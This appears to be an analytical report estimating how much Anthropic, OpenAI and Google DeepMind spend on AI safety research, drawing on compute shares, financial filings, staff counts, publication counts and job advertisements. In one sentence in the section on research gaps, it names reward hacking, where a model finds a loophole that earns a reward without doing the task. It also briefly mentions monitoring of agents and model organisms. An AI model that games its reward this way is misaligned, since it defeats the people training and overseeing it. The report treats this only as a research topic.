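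OpenAI's later *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how its researchers use coding agents, how quickly they write code and how many experiments they run. OpenAI suggests that an automated AI researcher could also work on safety or alignment. It would be useful to publish next how much of the automated work goes to safety.

| Developer | Figure | Date | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
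| Anthropic | About 6% | 13–20 July 2026 | Safety work, without mixed-purpose work or classifiers | AI R&D compute |
| Anthropic | About 12% (reports differ on its meaning) | 13–20 July 2026 | Safety work within AI-driven R&D, or all AI-driven R&D | Compute for AI-driven R&D, or all AI R&D compute |
| OpenAI | About 20% | August 2026 | Compute for monitoring | Monitored inference compute |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI and the leading Chinese developers | None known | | | |

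If another developer published a share, it might not be comparable with Anthropic's. IT之家 reported that Anthropic regards its measures as prototypes, and that comparisons between companies would need common methods and independent checks. In the example above, another developer doing the same work could report 16% instead of 6% by counting mixed-purpose work as safety.

### How outside researchers responded

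No outside researcher seems to have published a detailed response to the 6% figure. The closest are proposals from November 2026 on how companies should classify and report their compute. Lifland wants regular reports that outsiders verify, which would at least avoid relying on a single week.

Dean and Larsen's made-up disclosure lists 5.9% for other R&D, almost the same as Anthropic's figure. They present the numbers only as an example and may have had Anthropic in mind, so the match is not independent evidence that 6% is typical.

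Westover and Sheffield make the clearest case for a strict rule on mixed-purpose work. They worry that companies facing a limit on capabilities research would relabel some of it, so they would rather classify harmless work as capabilities than let work that speeds up AI escape the limit. They point out that the safest rule would be to treat everything a company does as capabilities work, but they want companies to be able to use their remaining compute to improve safety.

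They also say that how a company classifies work hardly matters if the work uses very little compute. That makes sense for a slowdown, since small jobs barely affect total compute use. But the classification matters for measuring safety research, because a small experiment can take a researcher months of thought and hardly any chip time.

Dean and Larsen likewise think the exact boundary is not that important, provided companies can't use "non-capabilities" compute in ways that greatly improve capabilities. Measuring how much safety research a company does would require a more precise boundary, because mixed-purpose work may use more compute than everything Anthropic counted as safety.

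## How much money does that amount to?

At Anthropic's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, 6% of its R&D compute would cost very roughly $1.2–1.8 billion a year. Researchers' pay would add perhaps another $50–270 million. These figures are illustrative and rest on several guesses, but no other frontier developer has published both the share of its R&D compute that goes to safety and the financial accounts needed to make even this rough an estimate.

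### What Anthropic has reported

Anthropic filed a prospectus to sell shares on 26 October 2026. In the first half of the year, it spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, against revenue of $16.286 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). A week later the company added its third-quarter results. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, put compute and infrastructure spending for that quarter at $9.863 billion, which is more than the total for the previous two quarters.

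| Period | Compute and infrastructure expense | The same rate over a full year |
|---|---|---|
| First nine months of 2025 | $4.381 billion | $5.8 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $8.945 billion | $17.9 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.863 billion | $39.5 billion |

The "$40 billion a year" that people now quote comes from the last row. Writing for Epoch AI in November 2026, Josh You calculated nearly the same annual rate in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* and compared it with $433 million in 2023. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the 2026 figures are unaudited, but they are still much better evidence than the leaks and projections estimators previously had to use.

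None of these lines separates safety from other spending. Compute and infrastructure covers chips running alignment experiments as well as chips answering customers' questions, and personnel includes the safety researchers. Nobody seems to have reported a dollar figure for safety from the prospectus, or from Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which has a chapter on solving the technical problems of AI safety. Anthropic says in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it keeps its safety and interpretability research inside the company, rather than in a charitable fund, because the work has "both a public benefit component and for-profit value". A company that sees the research this way has little reason to give it a separate line in its accounts.

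### Splitting compute between research and customers

Anthropic's 6% is a share of R&D compute, so the estimate must exclude compute used to serve customers. Epoch AI did this for 2025 using figures from the news site The Information. Anthropic had reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training models, which Epoch AI treated as R&D compute. The reported gross margin was 40%, so the direct cost of serving customers was the other 60% of its $4.5 billion revenue, or $2.7 billion. R&D was therefore about 60% of the $6.8 billion total.

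Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative", but the total can now be checked against the prospectus. Anthropic spent $4.4 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025, so Epoch's full-year total of $6.8 billion implies $2.4 billion in the last quarter. That looks about right, given that Anthropic spent about $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The split between research and serving customers remains unchecked.

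R&D takes a larger share at companies with fewer customers. Going by Epoch AI's figures, it was 79% at MiniMax for the first three quarters of 2025 and 95% at Z.ai for the first half. Anthropic sells far more than either, so its share should be lower and may well have fallen since 2025 as sales grew.

R&D's share of compute spending is harder to estimate for OpenAI. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, but gives no matching total for serving customers from which to calculate the share. An outsider could also easily get the R&D figure wrong, because only about $500 million, or 10%, went on the final training runs that produced released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

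The final runs are the part an outsider can price. For MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu estimated the number of calculations in each run and converted it to money:

cost = calculations ÷ (chip's peak speed per second × fraction of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

For most training, they assumed that chips run at 15–35% of their peak speed and rent for $1.50–3.00 an hour. Their standard chip peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second. At 25% of that speed and $2 an hour, a hypothetical run of 3 × 10²⁴ calculations would take 3.4 million chip-hours and cost $6.7 million. Across their full ranges, the same run could cost from $3.6 million to $17 million. Even a perfect estimate of the cost of training OpenAI's released models would have left out nine tenths of its R&D compute.

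Epoch AI's chip counts are useful for comparing companies, but they don't show how much computing goes to experiments rather than customers' queries. Epoch AI estimates how many chips OpenAI's data centres could run from their electrical power, assuming that each year's new capacity matches the mix of chips Nvidia sold that year. This gives about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

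Anthropic's R&D share of compute spending in 2026 therefore has to be assumed, and half to three quarters is a natural range around the 60% of 2025. Revenue provides a rough check on that range. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in $17.0 billion and spent $9.9 billion on compute. Serving customers would have cost 29% of revenue if half of the compute spending went to R&D, or 15% if three quarters did, compared with 60% in 2025.

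Serving costs must have fallen far since then, because by the third quarter all of Anthropic's compute came to only 58% of revenue. It is unclear whether they fell as far as 29% of revenue, and Sacra cautions that revenue divided by compute does not establish a gross margin. If serving customers still cost 40% of revenue, R&D would get only 31% of compute, well below the assumed range. The range may therefore be too high, and so may the dollar figures that depend on it.

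### From 6% to dollars

The conversion itself takes two lines:

$40 billion × 50% × 6% = $1.2 billion a year

$40 billion × 75% × 6% = $1.8 billion a year

With R&D at 31% of compute, the answer would be about $0.75 billion.

The $40 billion is one quarter's compute bill multiplied by four, and Anthropic has not spent that much in any year. If spending in the fourth quarter of 2026 only matches the third, compute for the calendar year will cost $28.7 billion, and the same calculation gives $0.9–1.3 billion. The 6% comes from a single week near the start of the third quarter, when Anthropic was probably spending less per week than it was by September.

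Another problem is that safety research's share of computing power may differ from its share of the bill, because Anthropic pays different prices under different contracts. The company said it bought $5.0 billion of the quarter's compute under short-term commitments, at prices significantly above those in its multi-year contracts (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). It has not said how much higher. If short-term prices were double, the short-term half of the bill would buy only a third of the computing power. A middling estimate of $1.5 billion for safety research would then fall to about $1.1 billion if safety researchers worked entirely on the cheaper chips, or rise to $2.2 billion if they worked entirely on the expensive ones. Most likely they use some of both.

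Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than final training runs do, because jobs fail, researchers stop to debug, and machines wait between runs. Most safety work consists of experiments, so if Anthropic's 6% counts calculations performed, safety would account for more than 6% of the chip-hours the company pays for. If the 6% already counts chip-hours, no correction is needed.

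Some of these errors make the estimates too high and others make them too low. The evidence supports a figure of about a billion dollars a year, give or take a factor of two, but nothing more precise.

### Adding the staff

Dina reports that Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on personnel in the third quarter, including $1.1 billion in shares. That averages about $323,000 for each of the roughly 5,300 people it employed at the end of September, or $1.3 million a year. Excluding shares, the average is about $460,000 a year. Both averages are slightly low because the company had fewer than 5,300 people for most of the quarter. AI researchers also probably earn more than the average employee.

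The number of safety researchers is much less certain than their pay. If Anthropic still has the 40 that McAleese guessed it had in September 2025, they would cost $52 million a year at the 2026 average. If their number has instead grown in proportion to the company's workforce, staying at the 2–4% implied by McAleese's guess in 2025, there are now 106–212 of them, costing $137–274 million a year.

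The lowest headcount looks doubtful when compared with the compute figure. If 40 people used $1.2–1.8 billion of compute a year, each would use $30–45 million. With 200 people, each would use $6–9 million, which is easier to believe. Either many more than 40 people do the work that Anthropic counts as safety, or the dollar figure for compute is too high.

Compute and pay together come to about $1.3–2.1 billion a year. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports total operating expenses of $17.5 billion for the quarter, an annual rate of $70 billion. Safety research would be 2–3% of that.

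### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which implies that it spent about $17 billion, a third as much, in 2025. A leaked financial statement supports that figure. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter analysis by capefearadvisors, relays that OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion and that close to half went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. The match is loose because OpenAI also had other suppliers.

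The share of OpenAI's R&D compute that goes to safety is unknown. If half to three quarters of the $50 billion goes to R&D, each percentage point of R&D compute is worth $250–375 million. At Anthropic's 6%, OpenAI's safety compute would be worth $1.5–2.3 billion, but there is no evidence that OpenAI devotes the same share to safety, and its R&D split for 2026 is also a guess.

For Google DeepMind, even total spending is unknown, because Alphabet, Google's parent company, includes DeepMind's costs in its own. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind had between about 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents of computing power in late 2025. The range is wide because outsiders don't know how much of Google's hardware DeepMind gets.

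OpenAI's compute costs about $10,000 per H100-equivalent per year ($17 billion divided by 1.7 million). At that rate, DeepMind's compute would cost $10–25 billion a year. But Google designs its own chips and runs its own data centres, so it probably pays less than OpenAI, which rents. On these figures, 1% of DeepMind's R&D compute could be worth anything from $50 million to $190 million, and the percentage that goes to safety would still have to be guessed.

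### Compared with independent safety organisations

The State of AI Report 2025, an annual survey led by the investor Nathan Benaich, put the combined 2025 spending of eleven leading US safety organisations at about $133 million. Anthropic's total operating expenses in the third quarter of 2026 averaged $190 million a day.

The estimate of $1.2–1.8 billion for Anthropic's safety compute is much larger than the eleven groups' total, but it is for a year later, and most of the gap comes from growth in Anthropic's compute bill over that year. If safety had also received 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute in 2025, it would have used about $250 million worth, less than twice the groups' total.

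The kinds of cost also differ, since an independent group spends most of its money on people and pays them far less than $1.3 million a year. McAleese's list has 514 technical safety staff outside the frontier developers, who would cost about $100 million at an assumed $200,000 each. Anthropic's safety payroll could be between half and nearly three times that amount, for at most 212 people. A dollar therefore buys much more of a researcher's time at an independent group, though that researcher may lack the chips or the access to unreleased models that some experiments need.

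There seems to be no comparable total for 2026, and money from Anthropic could soon make the 2025 figure obsolete. Rijo reports that the company's third-quarter costs included $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, fifteen times the eleven groups' combined spending. It is unknown how much will reach safety organisations. Anthropic also plans, if stockholders approve, to commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. The stake would be worth $48 billion on paper at the $965 billion valuation that Sacra gives for May 2026. The fund may make large donations to non-profits, but the example Anthropic gave was helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

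### Is the ratio 100 to 1?

People often say that the world spends 100 times as much on making AI more capable as on making it safe, usually without giving a date or defining either kind of spending. The claim has no clear single origin, but one likely source is a 2022 article by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. It estimated that about $50 million went towards reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, while companies and others spent billions on advancing AI's capabilities. The ratio would be 100 to 1 if capabilities spending was $5 billion.

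More recent figures give very different ratios depending on what goes on each side.

| Comparison | Date | Larger figure | Smaller figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's other R&D compute to its safety compute | July 2026 | 94% | 6% | 16 to 1 |
| Other staff to safety staff at four developers, from Olson's count | March 2026 | About 10,600 | About 373 | 28 to 1 |
| Anthropic's R&D compute to spending by eleven US safety groups | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $133 million | 31 to 1 |
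| All costs at OpenAI and Anthropic to spending by the same groups | 2025 | $43.7 billion | $133 million | 330 to 1 |

The 330 to 1 ratio includes every cost at two companies, even sales and serving customers, but doesn't count their own safety research as safety spending. It shows how little independent groups spend compared with the industry, but greatly overstates the ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending.

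The 16 to 1 ratio compares two shares of the same R&D compute, but it covers only one week at Anthropic, which has a stronger reputation for safety research than most of its rivals. The 94% also includes mixed-purpose work, some of which makes models safer. For Anthropic's ratio to reach 100 to 1, catastrophic-risk research would have to use only about 1% of its R&D compute, or a sixth of what the company counts as safety work, which seems low for Anthropic. At a developer like xAI, which has two or three safety staff by Olson's count, 100 to 1 could easily be an underestimate.

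## What do papers and job advertisements show?

Anthropic is the only developer with a published compute share, and the staff counts rest partly on guesses. Some researchers have therefore used research papers and job advertisements, which every large developer makes public. Both are dated and go back years, so they can show a trend, unlike Anthropic's compute figure, which covers a single week. Anyone can also repeat the count to check it. But companies publish and advertise for commercial reasons, so the counts can change even when the amount of safety research does not.

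### Sorting research by title

For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016–2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021–2025) and 233 entries from Google DeepMind's index of papers, which starts in 2023. Finke used Gemini Flash 3, a Google language model, to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else, then rounded the safety probability to yes or no. For each company, Finke fitted joined straight lines to show how the chance that a new item was about safety changed over time.

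The rounding can distort the count of mixed-purpose work. If ten posts each had a 40% chance of being about safety, none would be counted as safety posts, although the best guess is that four of them are.

Finke plotted the shares as curves, without giving percentages in the text. Anthropic's share fell steadily, OpenAI's rose, and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. Finke had expected Anthropic to be well ahead, and concluded that its reputation as the safety company is mostly left over from 2023.

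That conclusion is too strong for so little data. Finke calculated confidence intervals "at level 0.1", which presumably means 90% intervals. The intervals for the three companies overlap or nearly overlap. Anthropic's 86 posts come to about 17 a year. If seven of the 17 were about safety (41%), a simple 90% interval for that year would run from about 22% to 61%. Google DeepMind has about 78 papers a year, so the same share would give a narrower interval of 32% to 50%. Finke's curves also use data from neighbouring years, which narrows the intervals somewhat.

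Finke also warned against comparing Google DeepMind with the other two, because adding a paper to an index is not like putting a post on the company's front page. Finke thought the index probably gives a better idea of how researchers spend their time. But in the index, a short note counts as much as a paper that took a large team a year. Finke suggested using preprints instead, perhaps weighted by the number of authors.

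A reader of Finke's cross-post on LessWrong pointed out that Finke had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, the only place where the company publishes many of its safety posts. The reader listed 15 examples, including a joint evaluation exercise with OpenAI and work on "subliminal learning", both from 2025. If 35 of Anthropic's 86 posts were about safety, adding a dozen more safety posts would raise the share from 41% to 48%. The missing posts could also explain some of the decline in Finke's curve, since at least some of them date from the years when it was falling. Finke agreed to add them in a second version.

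Finke called the AI Safety Index a much better version of the exercise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, and includes a survey with questions about their safety teams. Anthropic received the highest overall grade and led in five of the six areas. However, the grades don't measure research spending, so a company could earn a good grade for its policies while spending very little on research.

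### A larger count, with a wider definition

Another reader pointed out that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its Gemini models, which lowers its safety share. Counting only papers on language models and similar systems removes much of that problem. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 such papers from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities.

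With the help of an OpenAI model, they classified 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research. Such research made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Both percentages are based on each institution's share of a paper's authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half an OpenAI paper.

The total of 9,439 equals the "all generative AI" papers in the table plus the safety papers. Either that row leaves out safety papers or the total counts them twice. Before the adjustment for authorship, the companies' share is 15% in the first case and 18% in the second, so the 16% doesn't depend much on which is true.

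The 16% figure depends heavily on Google. After the adjustment, Google and DeepMind have 969 of the companies' 1,527 papers, while OpenAI has 64 and Anthropic 62. If every paper from OpenAI and Anthropic were about safety, they would contribute only eight percentage points to the overall share. The 16% is therefore very weak evidence about either company.

The definition is also much wider than catastrophic-risk safety research. It covers harms at any stage of a product's life, including biased outputs and factual errors. Strauss and colleagues were mainly interested in problems that appear once people are using a product. To see which of these problems researchers neglect, they searched titles and abstracts for keywords and found 67 company papers on these topics (4%) and 217 university papers (6%).

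Companies had nine papers on medical settings and eight on misinformation, while the universities had 53 on each topic. Only six company papers dealt with behavioural problems such as persuasion, flattery and reward hacking, in which a model finds a loophole that earns a reward without doing the task. Strauss and colleagues found no papers from either group on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, and only four on moderation and filtering. Keyword searches miss papers that use other words, but the numbers are so low that the gaps are probably real.

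Most of these neglected risks are ordinary product harms. The companies' most cited safety work was on alignment and on testing models before release, which is closer to catastrophic-risk research. Strauss and colleagues criticize this focus and attribute it partly to commercial incentives and partly to the influence of people worried about existential risk. Someone who wants more work on catastrophic risks could see it as mildly good news, though "alignment" here includes a lot of mixed-purpose work.

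### The 2024 map of topics

The earlier *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) used a definition close to the narrow one: research that could help prevent large-scale accidents or misuse. It found 80 such papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, and put each in the category that fitted best.

| Topic | Papers |
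|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Model organisms (models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 |
| Interactions between several AI systems | 0 |
| Controlling AI systems that may be misaligned | 0 |

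The study gives no total for all research, so it doesn't show what share of the companies' research is on safety. Its largest category is the standard example of mixed-purpose work. Outside that category, the three companies published 49 safety papers in 31 months, or about 1.6 a month combined.

It is unclear what should count as a paper. In the LessWrong discussion *IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, the study team said it had included Anthropic's "Circuit Updates" because the company's website called them a paper, though Google DeepMind might have a higher bar. A commenter thought the total number of papers was tiny and took it as evidence that most safety research happens outside the leading companies. That is consistent with the finding in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that frontier developers employ only 15% of technical safety staff. Both sources miss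 work that companies don't disclose.

The map is now mainly of historical interest. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little incentive to work on model organisms, safety by design, or interactions between AI systems. Anthropic has since published more on model organisms, including one of the posts that Finke missed. The map's empty category on control is also out of date, since Anthropic and OpenAI now run monitors on their own agents. Strauss and colleagues reused part of the 2024 dataset in their broader count, but nobody seems to have repeated the narrower count for all of the companies' recent work.

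### What companies don't publish

One of Finke's readers argued that no one can answer the question from public data, because the relevant measure is the share of work on frontier language models that goes to safety, and companies publish little of that work. Finke had expected companies to publish successful results after about six months, but the reader replied that they rarely share research that would improve frontier models.

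A little algebra shows how much this could matter. If safety is a fraction *s* of all research, and a company publishes a fraction *a* of its safety work and *b* of everything else, safety's share of its publications is

*sa* ÷ (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*).

If safety is 6% of a company's research, and the company publishes half of its safety work and a tenth of its other work, then safety makes up 24% of its publications. If the company later publishes only a twentieth of its other work, the share rises to 39%, even though its research hasn't changed. OpenAI's rising curve could come from more safety research, more secrecy about other research, or both.

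There is some evidence of growing secrecy. Strauss and colleagues found signs that the companies and universities published less in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. They cite a press report that DeepMind may be withholding research for competitive reasons, and note that it had also shifted from pure research towards its Gemini products.

Companies also hold back safety work. Delaney and colleagues point out that some of it makes models more useful, so publishing it would help competitors, and that a paper on defences could help attackers get around them. Researchers may also not want to write a paper. Finke reported that safety researchers at Google DeepMind seemed to have more trouble getting permission to publish. These obstacles lower safety's share of published research, but for most companies the commercial value of capabilities research is probably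 a stronger reason for secrecy. Safety's share of published research therefore tends to be higher than its share of all research.

### Job advertisements

Companies that keep their research results secret may still have to advertise research jobs. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) analysed openings at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. Over the previous year, sales and related roles had risen from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Much of the increase came from technical staff who help customers adopt AI. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. As with compute, a low or falling share doesn't mean that research hiring fell, because total openings may have grown faster.

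Denain and Hutcheson give no separate figure for safety. The research share isn't an upper limit on the safety share, because companies also advertise safety jobs under engineering or policy. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page lists a daily archive of postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, updated on 25 November 2026. The page gives no safety share, but one could be calculated from the archive. In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Ho (2026) inferred Chinese developers' strategies from their job descriptions, which could also be used to calculate a safety share.

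The only counts so far that separate out safety come from much weaker sources. *What frontier AI labs are actually building*, an anonymous website last updated in May 2026, sorts job openings at 25 companies into categories. It lists 91 Anthropic openings, or 21% of the company's total, in three categories related to safety or compliance. That implies about 433 Anthropic openings in all.

| Anthropic roles counted, May 2026 | Openings | Share of about 433 |
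|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 18 | 4% |
| Adding trust and safety | 66 | 15% |
| Adding legal and compliance | 91 | 21% |

The narrowest category probably leaves out some relevant jobs. In July 2026, Axios' *Help wanted* described Anthropic's advertisements for experts on catastrophic harms, with salaries in the mid-to-upper $200,000s. The company said these experts test its systems and strengthen its defences before a model's release. A website could easily list these jobs under trust and safety, alongside jobs dealing with spam.

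The newsletter post *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* classified safety jobs differently, putting alignment and interpretability under research and grouping AI safety with security engineering. It found that Anthropic had the most safety openings of the three companies, and that OpenAI's alignment team wasn't publicly hiring.

That claim about OpenAI is doubtful. On 21 August 2026, FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page from a job-alert service, listed an OpenAI advertisement for an alignment researcher that had been open for two years, and one for a researcher in robustness and safety training that had been open for more than three. The newsletter's author, who had Claude do the sorting, may have missed them, or OpenAI may have taken them down for a while. FirstIn suggests that roles stay open this long because hiring standards are high, the pay is wrong or nobody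 accepts the job. OpenAI could equally be using one permanent advertisement to hire many people.

Denain and Hutcheson warn that a single listing might lead to one hire, ten or none. Anthropic, for example, added about 3,300 people between early February and the end of September 2026, nearly eight times the number of openings in the May count. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) notes that some people are hired without a listing on a careers page, especially senior people and those who come through personal contacts.

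### Compared with the staff and compute figures

By the narrow count, safety and alignment roles made up 4% of Anthropic's job openings in May 2026. That is close to the estimates of 2–4% of its staff in September 2025 and 6% of its R&D compute in July 2026. These are shares of different totals, so the match may be partly luck.

The openings also give a rough check on Anthropic's safety headcount. If 4.2% of the 3,300 new employees went into safety and alignment, that would be about 137 people. Adding the 40 that McAleese estimated for 2025 gives about 177, or 3.3% of the company. This is within the range of 106–212 used above to estimate the cost of safety staff. The calculation ignores departures and assumes that the mix of jobs in May was typical.

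In the same May count, 58 of OpenAI's roughly 670 openings, or 9%, were in trust and safety. The reported 200 safety staff, possibly from Olson's count, were 4.4% of the company in March. OpenAI may have been expanding that side of the company faster than the rest, but trust and safety is a different category from whatever the 200 covers. At Google DeepMind, six of about 67 openings were for safety and alignment, also 9%, though two fewer would have made it 6%.

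The evidence on trends at OpenAI conflicts. Finke's curve rises through 2025, but *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, published by 80,000 Hours in early 2025, reported fewer safety-relevant openings at OpenAI over the previous year. That decline fits Kokotajlo's account of departures from OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI may have rebuilt its safety teams in 2025, or published less of its other research. 80,000 Hours lists only jobs it thinks could help reduce the largest risks, so it may also have listed fewer OpenAI roles because it thought less of them. Both sources show increases at Google DeepMind.

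Anthropic's share of safety publications has fallen, but nobody has a series of comparable staff or compute figures for the company to check this against. Job advertisements may also become less useful for filling that gap, because a safety team can now expand its research considerably without advertising a job. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees, and that junior roles made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring.

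## What do the figures leave out, and could they be checked?

Every estimate so far misses some of what companies do to prevent catastrophes, and most include some work that does little to prevent one. Each error affects some figures and not others, so the errors don't simply cancel out. For example, a count of safety team staff leaves out someone who does safety research one day a week, but safety's share of compute may well include that person's experiments.

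### Spending that the figures miss

Staff counts are too low because they leave out people who contribute to safety research part-time, as McAleese acknowledged. This could also partly explain why Anthropic used 6% of its R&D compute for safety, while McAleese's guess implies that only 2–4% of its staff work on it. A company that labels each computing job can count safety work run by anyone, but a count based on team pages includes only members of the safety team.

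The figures leave out security because it falls outside the narrow definition of safety research. An estimate of everything a company spends on preventing catastrophes, including work that isn't research, should count part of the security budget. It shouldn't count all of it, since a company with no worries about catastrophe would still protect its trade secrets and its customers' data. The relevant amount is whatever the company spends beyond that, which would be hard to estimate even from inside the company.

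The figures also leave out money given to outside groups. Anthropic's third-quarter costs included $2.0 billion for matching its employees' donations. If a tenth of that reached safety organisations, the $200 million would be more than the eleven leading US groups spent in 2025. It would not appear in Anthropic's safety headcount or compute share, but it would eventually appear in the outside groups' accounts, so anyone adding company and independent spending together would have to avoid counting it twice.

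The largest omission may be the cost of delay. When OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, it gave up some progress without hiring anyone or buying a chip. If a new model would add $50 million a week to a company's profit, holding it back for two weeks would cost $100 million, and never releasing it would cost far more. For comparison, the rough estimate of $1.3–2.1 billion a year for Anthropic's safety research comes to $25–40 million a week.

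The cost of a delay is very uncertain, though. It is lower if the company can use the idle chips to serve customers, and higher if it loses those customers to a rival. Some delays also have ordinary commercial causes, such as a model that isn't good enough yet. Because delay isn't research, it should be counted separately. But a company with a small safety team that often holds models back may be giving up more for safety than one with a large team that never delays anything.

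Counts of papers leave out research that companies keep secret. Tan (2026) guesses that the leading developers have an "internal warehouse" of alignment science that they can never publish, because it is too close to their secrets about post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. This is plausible, and if true, the compute share probably misses much of the same work. Research that would reveal capabilities secrets usually improves capabilities, and Anthropic's rule for mixed-purpose work excludes such research from its 6%.

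### Safety work that mainly improves the product

Figures can also be too high, because some work labelled safety would have happened anyway to improve the product. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of this problem, examined the tests researchers use to measure safety.

The researchers first gave each of a large set of language models a single capability score. They used a statistical method, principal component analysis, to find the one number that best summarised each model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then checked how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability.

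Scores on many of the safety tests, including popular tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge, closely tracked models' general capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model and report a higher "safety" score without doing any safety research. Scores on tests of bias, and of resistance to tricks that get around a model's safeguards, tracked capability much less. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, safety scores got worse as models improved, because the better models knew more. Ren and colleagues concluded that safety research should pursue goals that are measurably distinct from general improvements in capability.

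The results come from models that are now very old, but the problem remains. A company that directs its safety budget at tests of the first kind may be funding capabilities research that it labels as safety research.

However, a correlation between capability and safety scores across models can't show what any particular project did. The developers of the most capable models may also do the most safety work, so the scores could rise together even if that work caused all of the improvement in safety. Some general improvements also prevent harm. A model that makes fewer innocent mistakes is safer in a hospital, whatever its developer's reasons for improving it. The correlation is a good reason to distrust rising safety scores as evidence of spending on safety, but a weaker reason to subtract any particular project from a total for safety spending.

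How much to subtract depends on the figure. Leaving out papers on human feedback cut Delaney and colleagues' 2024 map by nearly two fifths. Anthropic's 6% needs no such correction if the company followed its own rule. Olson's count of 373 safety staff might need a large one, because it is unclear what work those people do.

### When agents work most of the hours

A newer problem with staff counts is that people now do a small share of the work. In August 2026, Anthropic's AI agents worked an average of six hours for every employee hour across the company. In its research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the company's employment study posted on the forum PyTorchKR. People therefore worked about 14% of the combined hours across the company, and 5% in research.

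These ratios depend on how Anthropic counted. It added up the time that agents, and any helper agents they started, spent generating output and using tools. For employees, it counted 40 hours a week for each person. If they work 60 hours, the ratio falls from 6 to 4 for the company and from 19 to about 13 for research.

Anthropic excluded agents' waits of more than 30 minutes, but it is unclear whether it counted shorter ones as work. PyTorchKR reports that agents spent about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person to reply. If Anthropic counted many of the short waits, the ratios are much too high.

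They are also too low because they cover only agents that an employee directs. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), an article by Tencent Technology on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, notes that the 6 to 1 figure leaves out agents that run entirely on their own. When Anthropic counted both kinds, agents had already overtaken employees in March.

A team's share of the staff may now be very different from its share of the work. In the hypothetical company with 40 alignment researchers among 1,000 research staff, safety has 4% of the headcount, but its share of the hours worked depends on how many AI agents each group runs.

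| Agent hours per safety researcher's hour | Agent hours per other researcher's hour | Safety's share of all research hours |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 19 | 1.4% |
| 19 | 19 | 4.0% |
| 38 | 19 | 7.5% |

No developer has published agent hours for its safety teams, so any of the three rows could describe a real company. Safety researchers might use agents more than their colleagues do, because testing a model often means running it thousands of times with small variations. They might use them less if they don't trust agents to research how agents misbehave.

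An hour of an agent's work may also be worth much less than an hour of a person's. At Anthropic, the number of code changes each engineer submitted rose to 5.1 times its December 2025 level, well short of what the hours alone would suggest. The study compared 192 engineers who had started using agents with 74 who had not, and found that output rose after engineers adopted them. Engineers were no more likely to delete or undo the agents' code than code written by people. However, the engineers chose when to start using agents, so the comparison cannot fully isolate the agents' effect, and writing code is only part of safety research.

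Headcount may still be as useful as it ever was if the aim is to learn how many people could notice that something is going wrong. Wilmers and colleagues describe human attention as the bottleneck, and calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents write. A safety team can double its agents in an afternoon, but it can't increase as quickly the number of results that somebody has understood and checked.

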